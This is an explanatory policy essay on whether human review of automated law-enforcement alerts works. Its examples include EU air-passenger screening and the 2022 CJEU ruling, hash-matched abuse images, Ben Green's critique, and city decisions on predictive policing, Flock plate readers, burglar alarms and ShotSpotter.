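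The unit's software compares the records with databases of people and objects that the police are looking for, and tests them against criteria that officials have set in advance. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020) gives examples of these criteria: a ticket from a travel agency that traffickers are known to use, a route that is longer and more expensive than an ordinary traveller would choose, or luggage that doesn't fit the length of the trip.

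Either search can produce a hit. A member of staff must then review it individually "by non-automated means" before the unit may pass the passenger's data to the police or customs. Those authorities may not take a decision that seriously affects the passenger based only on the automated processing. Two human decisions are therefore required before a hit can have serious consequences for the passenger.

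The reviewers work within law enforcement, though, since their unit is a law enforcement authority or a branch of one, and its staff can include officers seconded from the police.

#### What the Court added in 2022

A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged its country's version of these rules. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), case C-817/19, the EU's highest court (the CJEU) upheld the Directive, but only by reading it much more narrowly than many governments had. A commentary on the ruling is titled *A Directive altered beyond recognition*.

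The Court accepted that the software makes many mistakes, and said the system's fitness for its purpose "essentially depends on the proper functioning of the subsequent verification". This is the first argument for sign-off, and the Court drew several practical consequences from it.

Reviewers need objective written criteria, so that two people in the same unit treat similar matches alike. They must keep records, and governments must give the unit enough staff and equipment. The unit must not pass on a match if the review finds nothing that could support a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime, or if the match looks discriminatory. The police must prefer the reviewer's finding to the software's result when the two conflict. Passengers who face a decision must be able to understand how the criteria work, without necessarily seeing them, so that they can decide whether to sue.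 If they sue, the court must be able to see the criteria and all the evidence. The passengers must be able to see them too, except where state security is at stake.

The CJEU also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria or weightings without human review. It reasoned that people might be unable to find out why such a program had flagged someone, which could make the individual review pointless. The deportation officer with the ELITE lead had much the same problem. This part of the ruling goes beyond requiring sign-off, because it also limits which software an agency may use.

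After the first six months, an outside body, not the Passenger Information Unit, must approve requests for full passenger data, according to the EU Fundamental Rights Agency's summary in *CJEU Case C-817/19*. The European Data Protection Board's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) explains that an independent-minded officer inside the investigating authority would not be enough. This independence requirement does not apply to the first review of a hit, which the unit does itself.

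#### What the 2019 figures do and don't show

In 2019 the software flagged 0.59% of passengers whose data the units had collected, and the reviewers passed on 0.11%, according to the European Commission. In 2018 the figures were 0.25% and 0.04%. Germany publishes more detail. The federal government's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026), a reply to questions in parliament, covers 176.9 million passengers in 2025. Its *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) covers 153.7 million passengers in 2024.

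| | Flagged by software | Passed on after review | Passed on, as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2018 | 0.25% | 0.04% | 16% |
| EU, 2019 | 0.59% | 0.11% | 19% |
| Germany, 2024 | 0.14% | 0.06% | 42% |
| Germany, 2025 | 0.14% | 0.06% | 41% |

The EU's reviewers rejected 84% of hits in 2018 and 81% in 2019, so they were clearly not approving whatever the software gave them. Without the review, police and customs would have received more than five times as many names in 2019. (The CJEU put the share rejected at "at least five out of six" for both years, which is slightly too high for 2019.)

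The Court described four out of five hits as incorrect, but some may have been right, because a reviewer may discard a hit that can't be confirmed. Airlines don't always collect a date of birth, and without one it can be impossible to tell a wanted man from somebody else with the same common name. One country told the European Commission that it had to discard a large majority of its matches for this reason. The European Data Protection Board (2021) was more careful in a letter to the Commission, calling such matches "false or at least unverifiable".

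The figures also don't show that the 0.11% were right. They record only that a reviewer thought the police should take a look, not what the police found or how many dangerous passengers the software never flagged. The European Commission itself warned that countries did not compile their statistics in a standard way and that the statistics were unsuitable for "hard quantitative analysis".

The Commission concluded that the system was well targeted because it left the vast majority of travellers alone. The European Data Protection Board applied the Commission's percentages to 924 million passengers a year and estimated that the software would flag about 5.45 million, and that reviewers would pass on the data of about 1.02 million. The estimate is rough because it applies 2019 rates to 2018 traffic and counts frequent flyers more than once. A million referrals a year is a lot for a system aimed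 at terrorism and serious crime, and the board doubted that the Commission's 13 case studies could justify it. One of them involved a fugitive convicted of drug offences whom the ordinary border check would have caught anyway.

In 2025 the German unit passed on 100,406 cases after review. Police or customs met the passenger, confirmed the match and took action 12,819 times, including 1,556 arrests, 5,408 open checks and 458 refusals of entry. Most of the other actions were establishing where someone lived or watching them discreetly, so the number of arrests understates how often the match was right. About three quarters of the cases (76,204) came from searches for objects, which would include things like stolen passports, and the government has not evaluated what came of them.

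If the government counted both figures the same way, about 24,200 referrals concerned wanted people, and a little over half led officers to the right passenger. Some of the others probably concerned passengers who had missed their flight, because airlines send data on everyone who books.

German reviewers forward 41%, while the EU average was 19%. They may have better data or looser standards, but the counting method also matters. The German government now groups all hits on one passenger and flight into a single case. The 2022 figures in a Bundestag paper counted each hit separately, and reviewers forwarded 87,845 of 441,608, or 20%. An agency can therefore change its apparent error rate by counting differently, even if its reviews stay the same.

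In 2025, 98% of the cases that German software flagged came from database matches. Reviewers mostly had to decide whether two records described the same person, which is fairly easy if the records are complete. Only 4,615 cases came from travel patterns, and the unit had 83 such patterns in use in October 2025. The argument about individual suspicion applies to these cases, but the government doesn't say how many of them the reviewers rejected. The evidence that human review works for air passengers is therefore mainly about matching names.

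The unit seems to have enough time to review its flagged cases. It had 100 filled posts in June 2026, and 247,042 flagged cases a year comes to about 11 per post per working day. Even if only a quarter of the staff reviewed cases, they would have about ten minutes for each, compared with 24 seconds in Baltimore. Flagged cases rose by 15% between 2024 and 2025, and the unit grew from 93 posts in October 2025 to 100 the following June. So although approval limits how many actions the unit can take, that limit has been rising along with the number of alerts.

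#### What governments did about it

By 2020 every member state had written the manual review into its law. But the European Commission found that four had failed to transpose the ban on discriminatory criteria correctly, and five had left out the duty on police not to discriminate in their decisions. This suggests that it is easier to legislate for a person to check each match than to control what the software looks for.

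EU countries have also been slow to apply the 2022 ruling. In March 2025 the European Data Protection Board still saw "a substantial lack of implementation efforts", though some countries had begun. The board also reads the ruling as requiring that the facts behind a search pattern be capable of supporting reasonable suspicion before any passenger goes through the software, rather than leaving that test until the review. On that reading, an agency could no longer rely on its reviewers to make up for a pattern that flags large numbers of innocent people.

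### Files that nobody had opened

*United States v. Wilson* (2021) concerns an alert that was correct. Google's software computes a "hash", a short code that is the same for identical copies, for files that people upload. Google keeps the hashes of images that its employees have viewed and identified as showing child sexual abuse. Four images that Luke Wilson attached to emails matched these hashes. Google automatically reported them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes such reports to the police.

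Nobody at Google or the center had opened Wilson's files. An agent in San Diego opened them without a warrant, confirmed that they showed abuse, and used a description of them to get warrants for Wilson's email account and home.

The Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches restrains the government, not private companies. If a company has already looked at something, the police may generally look at the same thing without a warrant, but they may not go further. The government argued that a hash match was equivalent to viewing the file, because a Google employee had once viewed an identical image. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed and overturned the conviction. It found that the agent had learned details from the pictures that Google's report did not contain, and that an employee's earlier look at somebody else's copy did not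 reduce Wilson's right to privacy in his email.

This reason for human involvement differs from most of those above. Nobody suggested that the software was wrong. The court wanted either a private person to have opened these particular files or a judge to approve the search, which protects privacy even when an alert is certain to be right. Police can still cite a hash match when they ask a judge for the warrant.

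Not all American courts agree. Appeals courts for other regions accepted hash matches in 2018 and 2020, and a California court upheld Wilson's separate state conviction on the same facts. In 2024 the federal appeals court in New York agreed with the Ninth Circuit about the search but admitted the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

Because of the ruling, police in the nine western states now begin handling a report by checking whether the company has stated that an employee viewed the file. If it has, they can open the file at once. Otherwise, they generally have to apply for a warrant and wait for a judge, and forces elsewhere often take the same precaution. Two reports about the same image can therefore move at different speeds. The delay is serious when a child may still be in danger. Companies can avoid it by having staff view every flagged file before reporting it,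 but people would then have to look at the images in millions of reports a year.

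## The case that human approval is not enough

Supporters of the third position want controls on decisions made before any alert, such as which software to buy, and some think public bodies should give up certain systems altogether.

### What the rules expect of reviewers

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, makes the most complete version of the argument. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policy documents, mostly laws, bills and official guidance. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green found the documents by looking for recent laws and following up news stories and academic articles, not by random sampling, and ten of them concern American risk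 scores that were already controversial. The counts are therefore a better guide to what kinds of rule exist than to how common each one is.

Green's main objection is that people can't do what these rules expect of them. A ban on "solely" automated decisions misses many of the most disputed systems, because a person already makes the final decision in courts and child welfare offices, and elsewhere a token approval may be enough to avoid the ban. Most of the research Green cites found that people often follow bad advice and reject good advice, although rules about discretion assume that officials will overrule the software when it is wrong. None of the seven documents that call for "meaningful" review defines the term. Several suggest explaining the software to reviewers, but in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

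He also sees a mismatch when an agency buys software because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to notice when it is wrong.

That argument is convincing for risk scores, where nobody can look up whether a defendant will be arrested again. It is much less convincing for matches between records, where the European reviewers of air passengers rejected about four matches in five. Green himself cites a study of child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their software's errors.

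His other objection applies even if reviewers are excellent. He argues that once a rule requires a person to check, legislators and courts stop asking whether the agency should use the system at all. His main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges see a defendant's risk score at sentencing as long as the score did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence on the ground that the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that the score is useless unless it can change a sentence, and if it can, the court's worries about error and bias return.

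This oversimplifies a little, because a judge can let a score tip a close case without letting it settle any case alone, as judges do with a character reference. But the Wisconsin court defended the score by saying that it had made no difference, which gives little reason to keep using it.

### Blame for the nearest person

Green also argues that human oversight moves blame down the hierarchy. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already named this effect in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), which describes how people can blame an accident on someone who had limited control over the machine. A car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash, but in Elish's version the human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. A summary by EPIC, an association of ethnographers, adds that this can happen unintentionally or by design.

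The writer John Naughton lists some of Elish's cases in Memex's *Moral crumple zones*: the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France jet, and the safety driver in an Uber self-driving car. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel seemed to show that the valve was shut, but it showed only that the system had sent the command to shut it. The operators made mistakes, partly because they thought the valve was shut.

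The Uber case is less clear. In 2018 one of the company's self-driving cars hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. Prosecutors charged the driver and not the company, but investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, so the driver was partly to blame.

Green applies the idea to a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a bad face recognition match. The companies behind the software blamed how police had used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. The same chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Detectives who knew that figure had every reason to check the match, as the chief implied, but the department's leaders had decided to give them a tool that was nearly always wrong.

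### Green's alternative: justify the system, then ask the public

Green would make an agency produce a written case for any high-stakes system before using it. Some uses would be forbidden from the start, and he offers face recognition and crime prediction as candidates. For the rest, the agency would have to consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how far it can trust the software. Trust here means that the software has passed rigorous tests for this particular task, that outsiders can inspect it, and that the standard rises with the harm a mistake would do. The answers lead to different arrangements:

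| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy software | Mainly or only software | Mainly or only people, with software where research shows a benefit |
| Untrustworthy software | Mainly or only people, with software where research shows a benefit | Only people |

A well-tested speed camera belongs in the top left box, where Green thinks too much human involvement could make decisions worse. On that point he is closer to defenders of unreviewed alerts than to supporters of sign-off.

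An agency that wants people and software to work together must also show that the combination works. Green suggests testing it with members of the public in a laboratory, then with the officials who would use the software, and monitoring how often they overrule the software once it is in use. Until an agency has such evidence, he would assume that the oversight fails.

The agency then publishes its case, and the public or an elected body decides. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It requires departments to report on a surveillance technology's uses and effects, discuss the report at an open meeting, and get the city council's approval. National agencies could invite comments on a system, as American agencies already do with draft regulations, and explain how they took them into account.

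This kind of review can find problems that never appear in an individual alert. In March 2026 the Berkeley PAB (2026), the Californian city's police oversight board, examined a proposed contract with Flock Safety, whose cameras photograph passing cars and check their number plates against lists of wanted vehicles. Under the proposed contract, a buyer of the company could take over the contract and the city's data without the city's consent. An officer checking an alert by comparing a plate with a photograph would have no reason to know about this term.

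### Places that stopped predicting crime

In 2011, the Californian city of Santa Cruz began a trial of software that forecasts where crimes will happen. In June 2020, its council voted unanimously to ban the software, along with face recognition. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Santa Cruz becomes the first U.S. city to ban predictive policing* (2020), critics said the forecasts sent officers back to places they had already policed, often Black or brown neighbourhoods. The police chief, Andy Mills, supported the ban. He thought the software could have worked if the police had used it to solve problems together with residents, but that they had used it "purely" for enforcement.

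The ban changed little in practice because Mills's department had already dropped the software in 2017, according to KQED. *Chapter 9.85* (2020) of the city's code also allows a system to be used if the council finds that peer-reviewed research supports it, that it protects civil rights and that it "will not perpetuate bias". Anyone injured by a violation can sue after giving the city 90 days to correct it. PredPol, which had supplied the software, endorsed the ordinance and said its product already met the conditions.

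New Orleans and Oakland soon passed similar bans. According to EFF, a digital rights group, Oakland was the first city to include one in a wider law on public approval of surveillance technology. Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) bans crime prediction and biometric surveillance, and clarifies when staff must notify a privacy commission or ask the council before acquiring other surveillance technology.

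In the English West Midlands, an ethics committee of outside experts advises the police and the elected commissioner who oversees them. In 2020 it considered software, funded by the Home Office, that was meant to predict who would commit a first serious offence with a gun or knife within two years. The developers had claimed an accuracy of up to 75%. They then found an error in how they had prepared the training data, which no officer reviewing one person's score could have spotted. With the error fixed, accuracy fell below 20%. The committee unanimously declined to support the tool in that form, and the developers stopped work on it. The case is weak evidence of what would happen if the committee opposed a tool that worked, because the committee has no veto and this tool had already failed.

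The European Union has gone further than requiring human approval and banned some crime-prediction software. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act classed most of the police uses that campaigners wanted to ban as "high-risk" instead of prohibiting them. The European Parliament pushed for more bans, and Article 5 of the final Act prohibits software that predicts, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. The reasoning is that people are innocent until proven guilty and that the state should judge them on what they have done.

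The ban took effect in February 2025. The word "solely" in the ban refers to the evidence, not to whether a person is involved, so an officer's signature doesn't legalize an assessment based only on a profile. Software may still support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. This leaves a gap, because police could add a few facts to a profile and argue about whether they were enough. The Commission's guidelines also generally exclude forecasts about locations from the ban, so Santa Cruz's old software would probably be legal in Europe.

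### A court that objected to the law behind the searches

In February 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on police software that links separate databases to find connections between people. The state of Hesse used a product from Palantir, and Hamburg had passed a similar law but had not yet used it. Officers ran the searches themselves, so a person was involved throughout.

The Court found both laws unconstitutional anyway. It held that combining data in this way can reveal new and intimate things about people, including those with no link to a crime, and so interferes with their right to control information about themselves. A parliament may allow that, but the more the software can reveal, the more serious and specific the danger must be before police use it. The two laws set few limits on the data or the methods, and allowed searches to prevent crime without a sufficiently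 specific danger.

Hamburg's provision became void at once. Hesse had until the end of September 2023 to rewrite its law. It did so that summer and kept the software. Bavaria's police have since adopted Palantir software too, under a 2024 law that civil liberties lawyers challenged before the same court in 2025. The ruling forced politicians to debate and write down when police may search, which is roughly what Green wants from public approval, but it didn't reduce the number of states using the technology.

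### Cities that switched off plate readers

The largest wave of refusals concerns Flock. Smalley (2026) reports in *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* that there have been more than 200 contract terminations since 2021, over 90 of them in August 2026 alone. Cambridge, whose ordinance Green admired, is among the cities that have left. The figures come from the *Flock Termination Tracker*, which Secure Justice, a campaigning non-profit, maintains with help from volunteers. The tracker also counts pauses and contracts that cities let lapse.

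Few of these decisions were mainly about wrong alerts. In January 2026, Santa Cruz's council voted 6–1 to end its contract with Flock (the 2020 ban did not cover plate readers) after reports that outside agencies had accessed local data for federal immigration officers, according to Santa Cruz Local's *Santa Cruz leaders vote to terminate contract with Flock* (2026). Mountain View, also in California, left Flock after its police chief disclosed that unauthorised agencies had been searching the city's data for more than a year, San José Spotlight reported. Careful review of each alert would not have prevented either problem, because the outsiders were searching stored records rather than responding to the city's alerts.

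According to Smalley, an inspector general's audit alleged that in two months Los Angeles police investigated 161 car owners whose vehicles Flock had wrongly flagged as stolen. Yet when the department announced in July 2026 that it would not renew its contract, it objected to terms that gave Flock ownership of the data. The civilian board that oversees the police now requires public input and its own vote before any new plate-reader contract. In September the department was still negotiating with Flock.

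San Diego has now shut down two camera systems. PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article that a local campaign group reposted, describes how the city agreed in 2016 to spend $30 million on streetlights with sensors, mainly to monitor traffic and parking. The police began using the cameras in 2018, residents objected, and the city shut the system down in 2020. The city later began requiring council approval for surveillance technology, and in 2023 the council approved 500 new cameras with Flock plate readers.

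In mid-2026 most of the San Diego City Council still wanted to keep the city's Flock cameras, according to PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026). Five months later the council voted 7–0 to stop using them. NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026) reported that several members had changed their minds around the time an officer came under suspicion of using the cameras to track a domestic violence victim. By noon the day after the vote, the police had lost access, except for two administrators who were closing the system down. The city kept images already saved as evidence and asked Flock to erase the rest.

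A city can end a contract and still keep using the technology. Santa Cruz left open the possibility of another supplier. But Albany, California, also rejected a smaller replacement system from Motorola (Aleksey, 2026, *Flock is out*), and Tempe switched off all 33 of its readers without hiring another supplier (Centers, 2026, *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay*).

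### The cost of saying no

San Diego's first cameras helped the police investigate a fatal shooting at a restaurant. They also filmed a sheriff's deputy shooting a fleeing man, and prosecutors used the footage to convict the deputy. So people who distrust the police also lose useful evidence when a city switches its cameras off. Individual cases can't show how many crimes would have gone unsolved without the cameras, but a city that considers only the harms of such systems will reject some systems that are worth having.

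Brian MacDonald, PredPol's chief executive, similarly told the Los Angeles Times that without software, officers choose where to patrol by intuition, which can also be biased. Green's proposal puts the burden of proof on the new system, even though the old practice may never have passed any test. Green correctly answers that an agency that rejects software can still reform its methods in other ways, but his procedure doesn't require it to.

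Approval also takes time. A small police force can't run laboratory experiments on its own officers, and relying on another city's results is risky because, as Green points out, results depend on local working habits. Emergencies are easier to deal with. Oakland, for example, lets its police use unapproved equipment in urgent situations and report it afterwards.

A vote also doesn't settle the matter for long. New Orleans loosened its ban on face recognition within two years, and San Diego has changed course repeatedly. These changes make budgets hard to plan, but they also let a council act on what it learns, such as an officer's misuse of the cameras. Elected officials can disagree with each other too. Chicago's mayor ended the city's use of gunshot sensors against the wishes of most of the council.

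One city's refusal also applies only within its borders. Lookout found Flock cameras still running elsewhere in Santa Cruz County after the city had left the network. LAist reported that a South Pasadena council member who opposed cancelling pointed out that neighbouring cities used the same network.

Public approval and sign-off can be combined. The EU ruling on air passengers pairs individual review with limits on the software, and Green would keep human review wherever an agency can show that it works. A council could approve plate readers on condition that an officer confirms each match before a stop and that the department publishes how often officers reject matches. The council would then have some evidence about the officers' reviews when the contract came up for renewal.

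## Whether alerts draw police away from other work: burglar alarms and gunshot sensors

Police were answering automated alerts from burglar alarms long before cities installed gunshot sensors. When a sensor detects movement or an opened door, a monitoring company, sometimes in another state, telephones the owner. If nobody answers, or the person who answers gives the wrong code, the company calls the police. Its employee can't see the building, so in most cities the police send a patrol car before anyone has checked for a burglar.

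Burglar alarms make up 10–20% of calls to American police, and 94–99% of these calls are false alarms, according to *Burglary reduction and improved police performance through private alarm response* (Blackstone, Hakim and Meehan, 2020). Owners set off some by mistyping their codes, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Problem of False Burglar Alarms* lists roaming pets and helium balloons among the other causes. Each false alarm usually occupies two officers for about 20 minutes.

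Many police forces responded to alert fatigue by giving burglar alarms low priority. Officers in Salt Lake City took 40 minutes on average to reach one, and a study of Californian cities counted 8 arrests from 16,000 responses. Under this policy, the few owners with a real burglar wait as long as everyone else.

Alarms can also affect where officers work. Richer households own more alarms, even though poorer households are burgled more often. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that if a force assigns officers by the number of calls, it may send more officers to areas with many false alarms than to areas with many crimes.

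### Salt Lake City's rule

On 1 December 2000 Salt Lake City stopped sending officers to burglar alarms until someone had confirmed signs of a break-in, a policy called verified response. An alarm company can send a private guard, usually for $35 a visit, to look for signs such as a forced door. If the guard finds any and calls the police, officers treat the call as top priority. They still go straight to alarms that people set off by hand, such as a shop's robbery button.

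The police answered 9,439 alarms in 2000, 898 in 2001 and 350 in 2016. Most of the remaining calls came from panic and robbery buttons, and about 99% of those were false too.

The Salt Lake City Police Department's *Verified Response* puts the first-year saving at 8,482 officer hours. False alarms fell by the same number, so the department seems to have counted one hour for each. If each false alarm took two officers 20 minutes, the saving would be about 5,700 hours, the annual working time of three or four officers. That is still useful to a force with around 200 officers on patrol.

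The department's count of valid alarms also fell, from 64 to 5. Guards probably reported most of the other break-ins as burglaries in progress, which would put them in a different category, but the figures are not enough to confirm this.

Officers also reached other emergencies faster. Their average time from dispatch to arrival for the most urgent calls fell from 12 minutes 4 seconds in 2000 to 11:12 in 2001 and 5:32 in 2002. The alarm calls disappeared in the first year, but most of the improvement came in the second. Blackstone and colleagues suggest that the department needed time to adjust its plans. They also mention that Utah widened the main motorway through the city at the time, and that the city hosted the Winter Olympics in February 2002. However, the number of patrol officers fell from 239 to 198 in 2001, which should have slowed responses. Verified response probably helped, but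 the department's own claim of a "nearly one minute" improvement is a safer estimate than the six and a half minutes in the raw figures.

#### The artificial twin

To estimate what would have happened without the rule, Blackstone and colleagues used a method called synthetic control. They collected figures from nine cities without verified response and gave each city a weight, so that the weighted average resembled Salt Lake City before the rule in population, income, unemployment, police numbers, alarms and burglaries. This average is an artificial twin that never adopted the policy. The estimated effect in year t is then

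effect(t) = actual figure for Salt Lake City(t) − Σ w(k) · figure for city k(t)

where w(k) is the weight of city k and the weights add up to 1.

On average, the real city's police answered 8,253 fewer alarms a year than the twin's, a difference equal to 87% of the 2000 figure. The real city also had 560 fewer burglaries a year, or 26%.

The first result is expected, since the police had stopped responding. The burglary result is much weaker. The comparison used only three years of data from before the rule, the researchers filled gaps in some cities' data with estimates, and the twin's alarm figures did not fit the real ones well even before 2001. The researchers write that "we do not claim causation".

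Burglaries in Salt Lake City did not fall at first, either. There were 2,169 in 2000, 2,512 in 2002 and 2,177 in 2010, so for the first ten years the estimated benefit comes almost entirely from burglaries rising in the twin. Stockton, California, supplies 27% of the burglary twin, but it laid off police officers and filed for bankruptcy in 2012, which makes it a doubtful guide to what would have happened in Utah. The researchers' ordinary regressions gave reductions as small as 7%, and not all of the reductions were statistically significant.

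Alarm companies drew the opposite conclusion from the same period and told other cities that burglaries had risen after the rule. Burglaries did rise by 16% in two years, but the 2002 total was still below the 1998 total of 2,831. These figures are not good evidence that verified response either encouraged or deterred burglars.

### Milwaukee's alarms fell 97% and Aurora's 8%

Other cities copied the policy with very different results. Blackstone and colleagues obtained these counts of false alarms from police departments:

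| City | Year before the rule | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milwaukee, Wisconsin | 16,343 | 530 | −97% |
| Burien, Washington | 1,041 | 119 | −89% |
| Breckenridge, Colorado | 738 | 562 | −24% |
| Lakewood, Colorado | 7,111 | 5,979 | −16% |
| Aurora, Colorado | 14,311 | 13,180 | −8% |
| Broomfield, Colorado | 2,508 | 2,334 | −7% |

All the small changes are in Colorado, and the researchers suspect that cities there gave owners a long grace period or didn't fine them at all. A senior police official in Broomfield told them that the city rarely imposed fines and let officers answer alarms when they weren't busy, because it was good for relations with residents. An owner there had little reason to pay a guard when a police officer would probably come for free. Salt Lake City, by contrast, charges $50 for the first false alarm that officers attend and up to $400 for later ones.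 The same explanation may hold for Aurora, but the evidence comes from Broomfield.

Broomfield's practice may not be wasteful. The official said the city had enough officers, and an officer with nothing urgent to do gives up little by checking a house. When callers are waiting, the same visit keeps an officer from helping them. A city could require verification only on busy nights, but alarm owners would then not know what service they were paying for.

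### Seattle's version and the industry's objections

Seattle adopted a similar rule in 2024. The Seattle Police Department's *Monitored Alarms* reports that alarm companies made about 13,000 burglary calls in 2023, and fewer than 4% led to an arrest or a crime report. Officers now respond only if there is audio, video, a panic alarm or an eyewitness. The department gives no results for the period since the change. Based on the 2023 figures, the rule can have affected the response to at most 520 real crimes a year, and fewer if some of those came with a video or a witness.

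Seattle's acceptance of audio as verification may be a weak point. Police in London, Fremont, Salt Lake City and Burien found that 80% to 96% of alarms that a company had checked by listening were still false, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Responses to the Problem of False Burglar Alarms*. Those figures are about twenty years old, and the equipment may have improved since.

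Alarm companies fought these rules hard and defeated them in many cities. They argue that customers expect a police officer, that officers are better trained than guards to confront a burglar, and that guards may take a long time to reach thinly populated areas. These points are reasonable, but Salt Lake City's customers were waiting 40 minutes for the police, and private guards typically arrive in 6 to 15. The companies prefer a rule requiring them to call a second phone number before calling the police, which cuts false alarms by about 25% to 40%.

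Alarm companies also had sales to protect. Blackstone and colleagues compared five-year averages and found that new alarm permits in Salt Lake City fell by 62%, although the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that local companies described their sales as similar and their revenues as higher. Blackstone and colleagues roughly estimated that the average alarm owner was $103 a year worse off and other households were $9 better off. The alarm owners were few and noticed the loss, but most other households did not know they had been paying for their neighbours' alarms.

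Verified response works for the police partly because someone else pays for the check. Even if a guard finds nothing on 99 visits out of 100, those visits use no police time. Few public bodies can pass the checking to someone else. HMRC comes close with its notice letters, which leave families to prove that they still live in Britain, but those families had no choice in the matter, whereas alarm owners chose to buy their alarms.

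### Gunshot sensors and the check by ear

ShotSpotter's microphones are mounted on street lights and buildings. A bang reaches each microphone at a slightly different time, and software uses the differences to calculate where the sound came from. The software also checks whether the sound resembles gunfire.

So a person does examine each case, but that person works for the supplier and has only a recording. A guard outside a shop can see that nobody has broken in, whereas this reviewer can judge whether a bang was a gunshot but not whether anyone is hurt or whether the police will find anything when they arrive.

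In Chicago, gunshot alerts went to a police support centre and then to a dispatcher, who gave them the same priority as the most serious 911 calls. Officers had to search within 25 metres of the reported location for victims, witnesses and evidence.

SoundThinking put its accuracy for 2019 to 2021 at 97%, with a false positive rate of about 0.5%. In a draft study, the economists Topper and Ferrazares (2024) note that no one had independently tested those numbers. Testing them is hard because a gunshot often leaves no trace. For example, someone may fire from a car and drive off with the empty cartridge cases.

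### What officers found at the scene

Chicago's inspector general published the best-known count in August 2021. Between January 2020 and May 2021, ShotSpotter sent the city's police 50,176 alerts, and officers recorded evidence of a gun offence after 4,556 of them, or 9.1%. The police had recorded an outcome for only 41,830 of the alerts, and the share among those was 10.9%.

A police chief can use the count to see how often a trip gave officers something to work with, which was about one time in ten. Neither figure shows what share of alerts were real gunfire, because the other 90% include real shots that left no evidence as well as fireworks, and nobody knows the proportions.

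New York City's comptroller reached a similar result in a 2024 audit. In June 2023, officers responded to 940 alerts and confirmed 122 shootings, or 13%. They judged 47 alerts unfounded and could not confirm the other 771 either way. The comptroller, Brad Lander, said the police were "wasting precious time and money on this technology".

Later figures from Chicago look better. CBS News reported that the city's police received 29,829 alerts in the first eight months of 2024, found cartridge cases in most responses and recovered 470 weapons. Better microphones can't explain a rise from one in ten to more than half. More likely, the police changed how they recorded evidence, or the two counts measure different things.

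The inspector general's 2021 report also found that some officers had begun to cite the frequency of gunshot alerts in an area as one of their reasons for stopping or searching people there. Residents then come under suspicion because of where they are, and that would still happen if a reviewer rejected every alert caused by fireworks.

Chicago later agreed to pay $90,000 to settle a lawsuit alleging that officers used alerts as a pretext for stops and searches, according to WTTW News' *CPD Officers Responded Faster to 911 Calls on South, West Sides* (2026). The city will pay another $500,000 to a man whom prosecutors charged with a 2020 murder on the basis of an alert. The cost of the system should include these settlements, although they are not findings of fault.

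### Slower answers to other emergencies

The strongest evidence that alerts draw police away from other work comes from *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2026), published online in July by the Journal of Human Resources. It relies on the gradual introduction of ShotSpotter in Chicago, where 12 of the 22 police districts got the sensors between January 2017 and May 2018 and the other ten never did. Under this difference-in-differences design, the sensors are a plausible cause of slower responses if response times rose in each district after its sensors went live, and rose by more than in districts without sensors.

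For emergency calls unrelated to gunfire, dispatchers took 22% longer to send an officer, and officers arrived 13% later. The chance of an arrest fell by 9%.

The 2024 draft, whose estimates were almost the same, gives the underlying figures for the most urgent class of 911 calls from 2016 to 2022. Dispatching an officer took about five minutes on average and arrival about 13, so the delays were roughly one minute for dispatch and two for arrival. Only 3% of these calls led to an arrest, so a 9% fall means about one fewer arrest per 370 calls. Officers also took 69 seconds longer to reach calls where they were supporting an ambulance crew, who sometimes have to wait for the police before treating anyone.

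The mechanism is simple. The sensors produced about 70 dispatches a day across the city, and three or more officers typically spent 20 minutes on each. That is about 75 officer hours a day, or six per district. Delays were much longer on days with fewer officers:

| | Slower dispatch | Later arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Days with more officers than usual | 14% | 8% |
| Days with fewer officers than usual | 27% | 17% |

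Within the covered districts, each extra alert in a day added about 6 seconds to the average dispatch time. A typical district had six alerts a day, which would add 36 seconds, or a bit over half of the total delay.

Six hours is less than 3% of a district's daily officer time, even on the most thinly staffed day in the data. So little work can cause such a delay because waits grow faster as officers get busier. In the simplest model of a queue, the average wait is proportional to u/(1 − u), where u is the share of time that staff are busy. If that share rises from 90% to 92%, the ratio rises from 9 to 11.5, and callers wait 28% longer. Chicago's districts are more complicated than this model, but a little extra work makes waits much longer in any service that is already close to its limit.

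The design has weaknesses. Chicago put sensors in its most violent districts first, so the comparison is fair only if response times there would otherwise have followed the same trend as in the other districts. Topper and Ferrazares found no sign of a different trend in the year before the sensors were installed. The city was also opening police support centres with crime-prediction software, on average within 73 days of installing the sensors, but the result did not change when they accounted for these centres. When they dropped the ten districts that never had sensors, the estimates stayed positive but became too imprecise to rely on.

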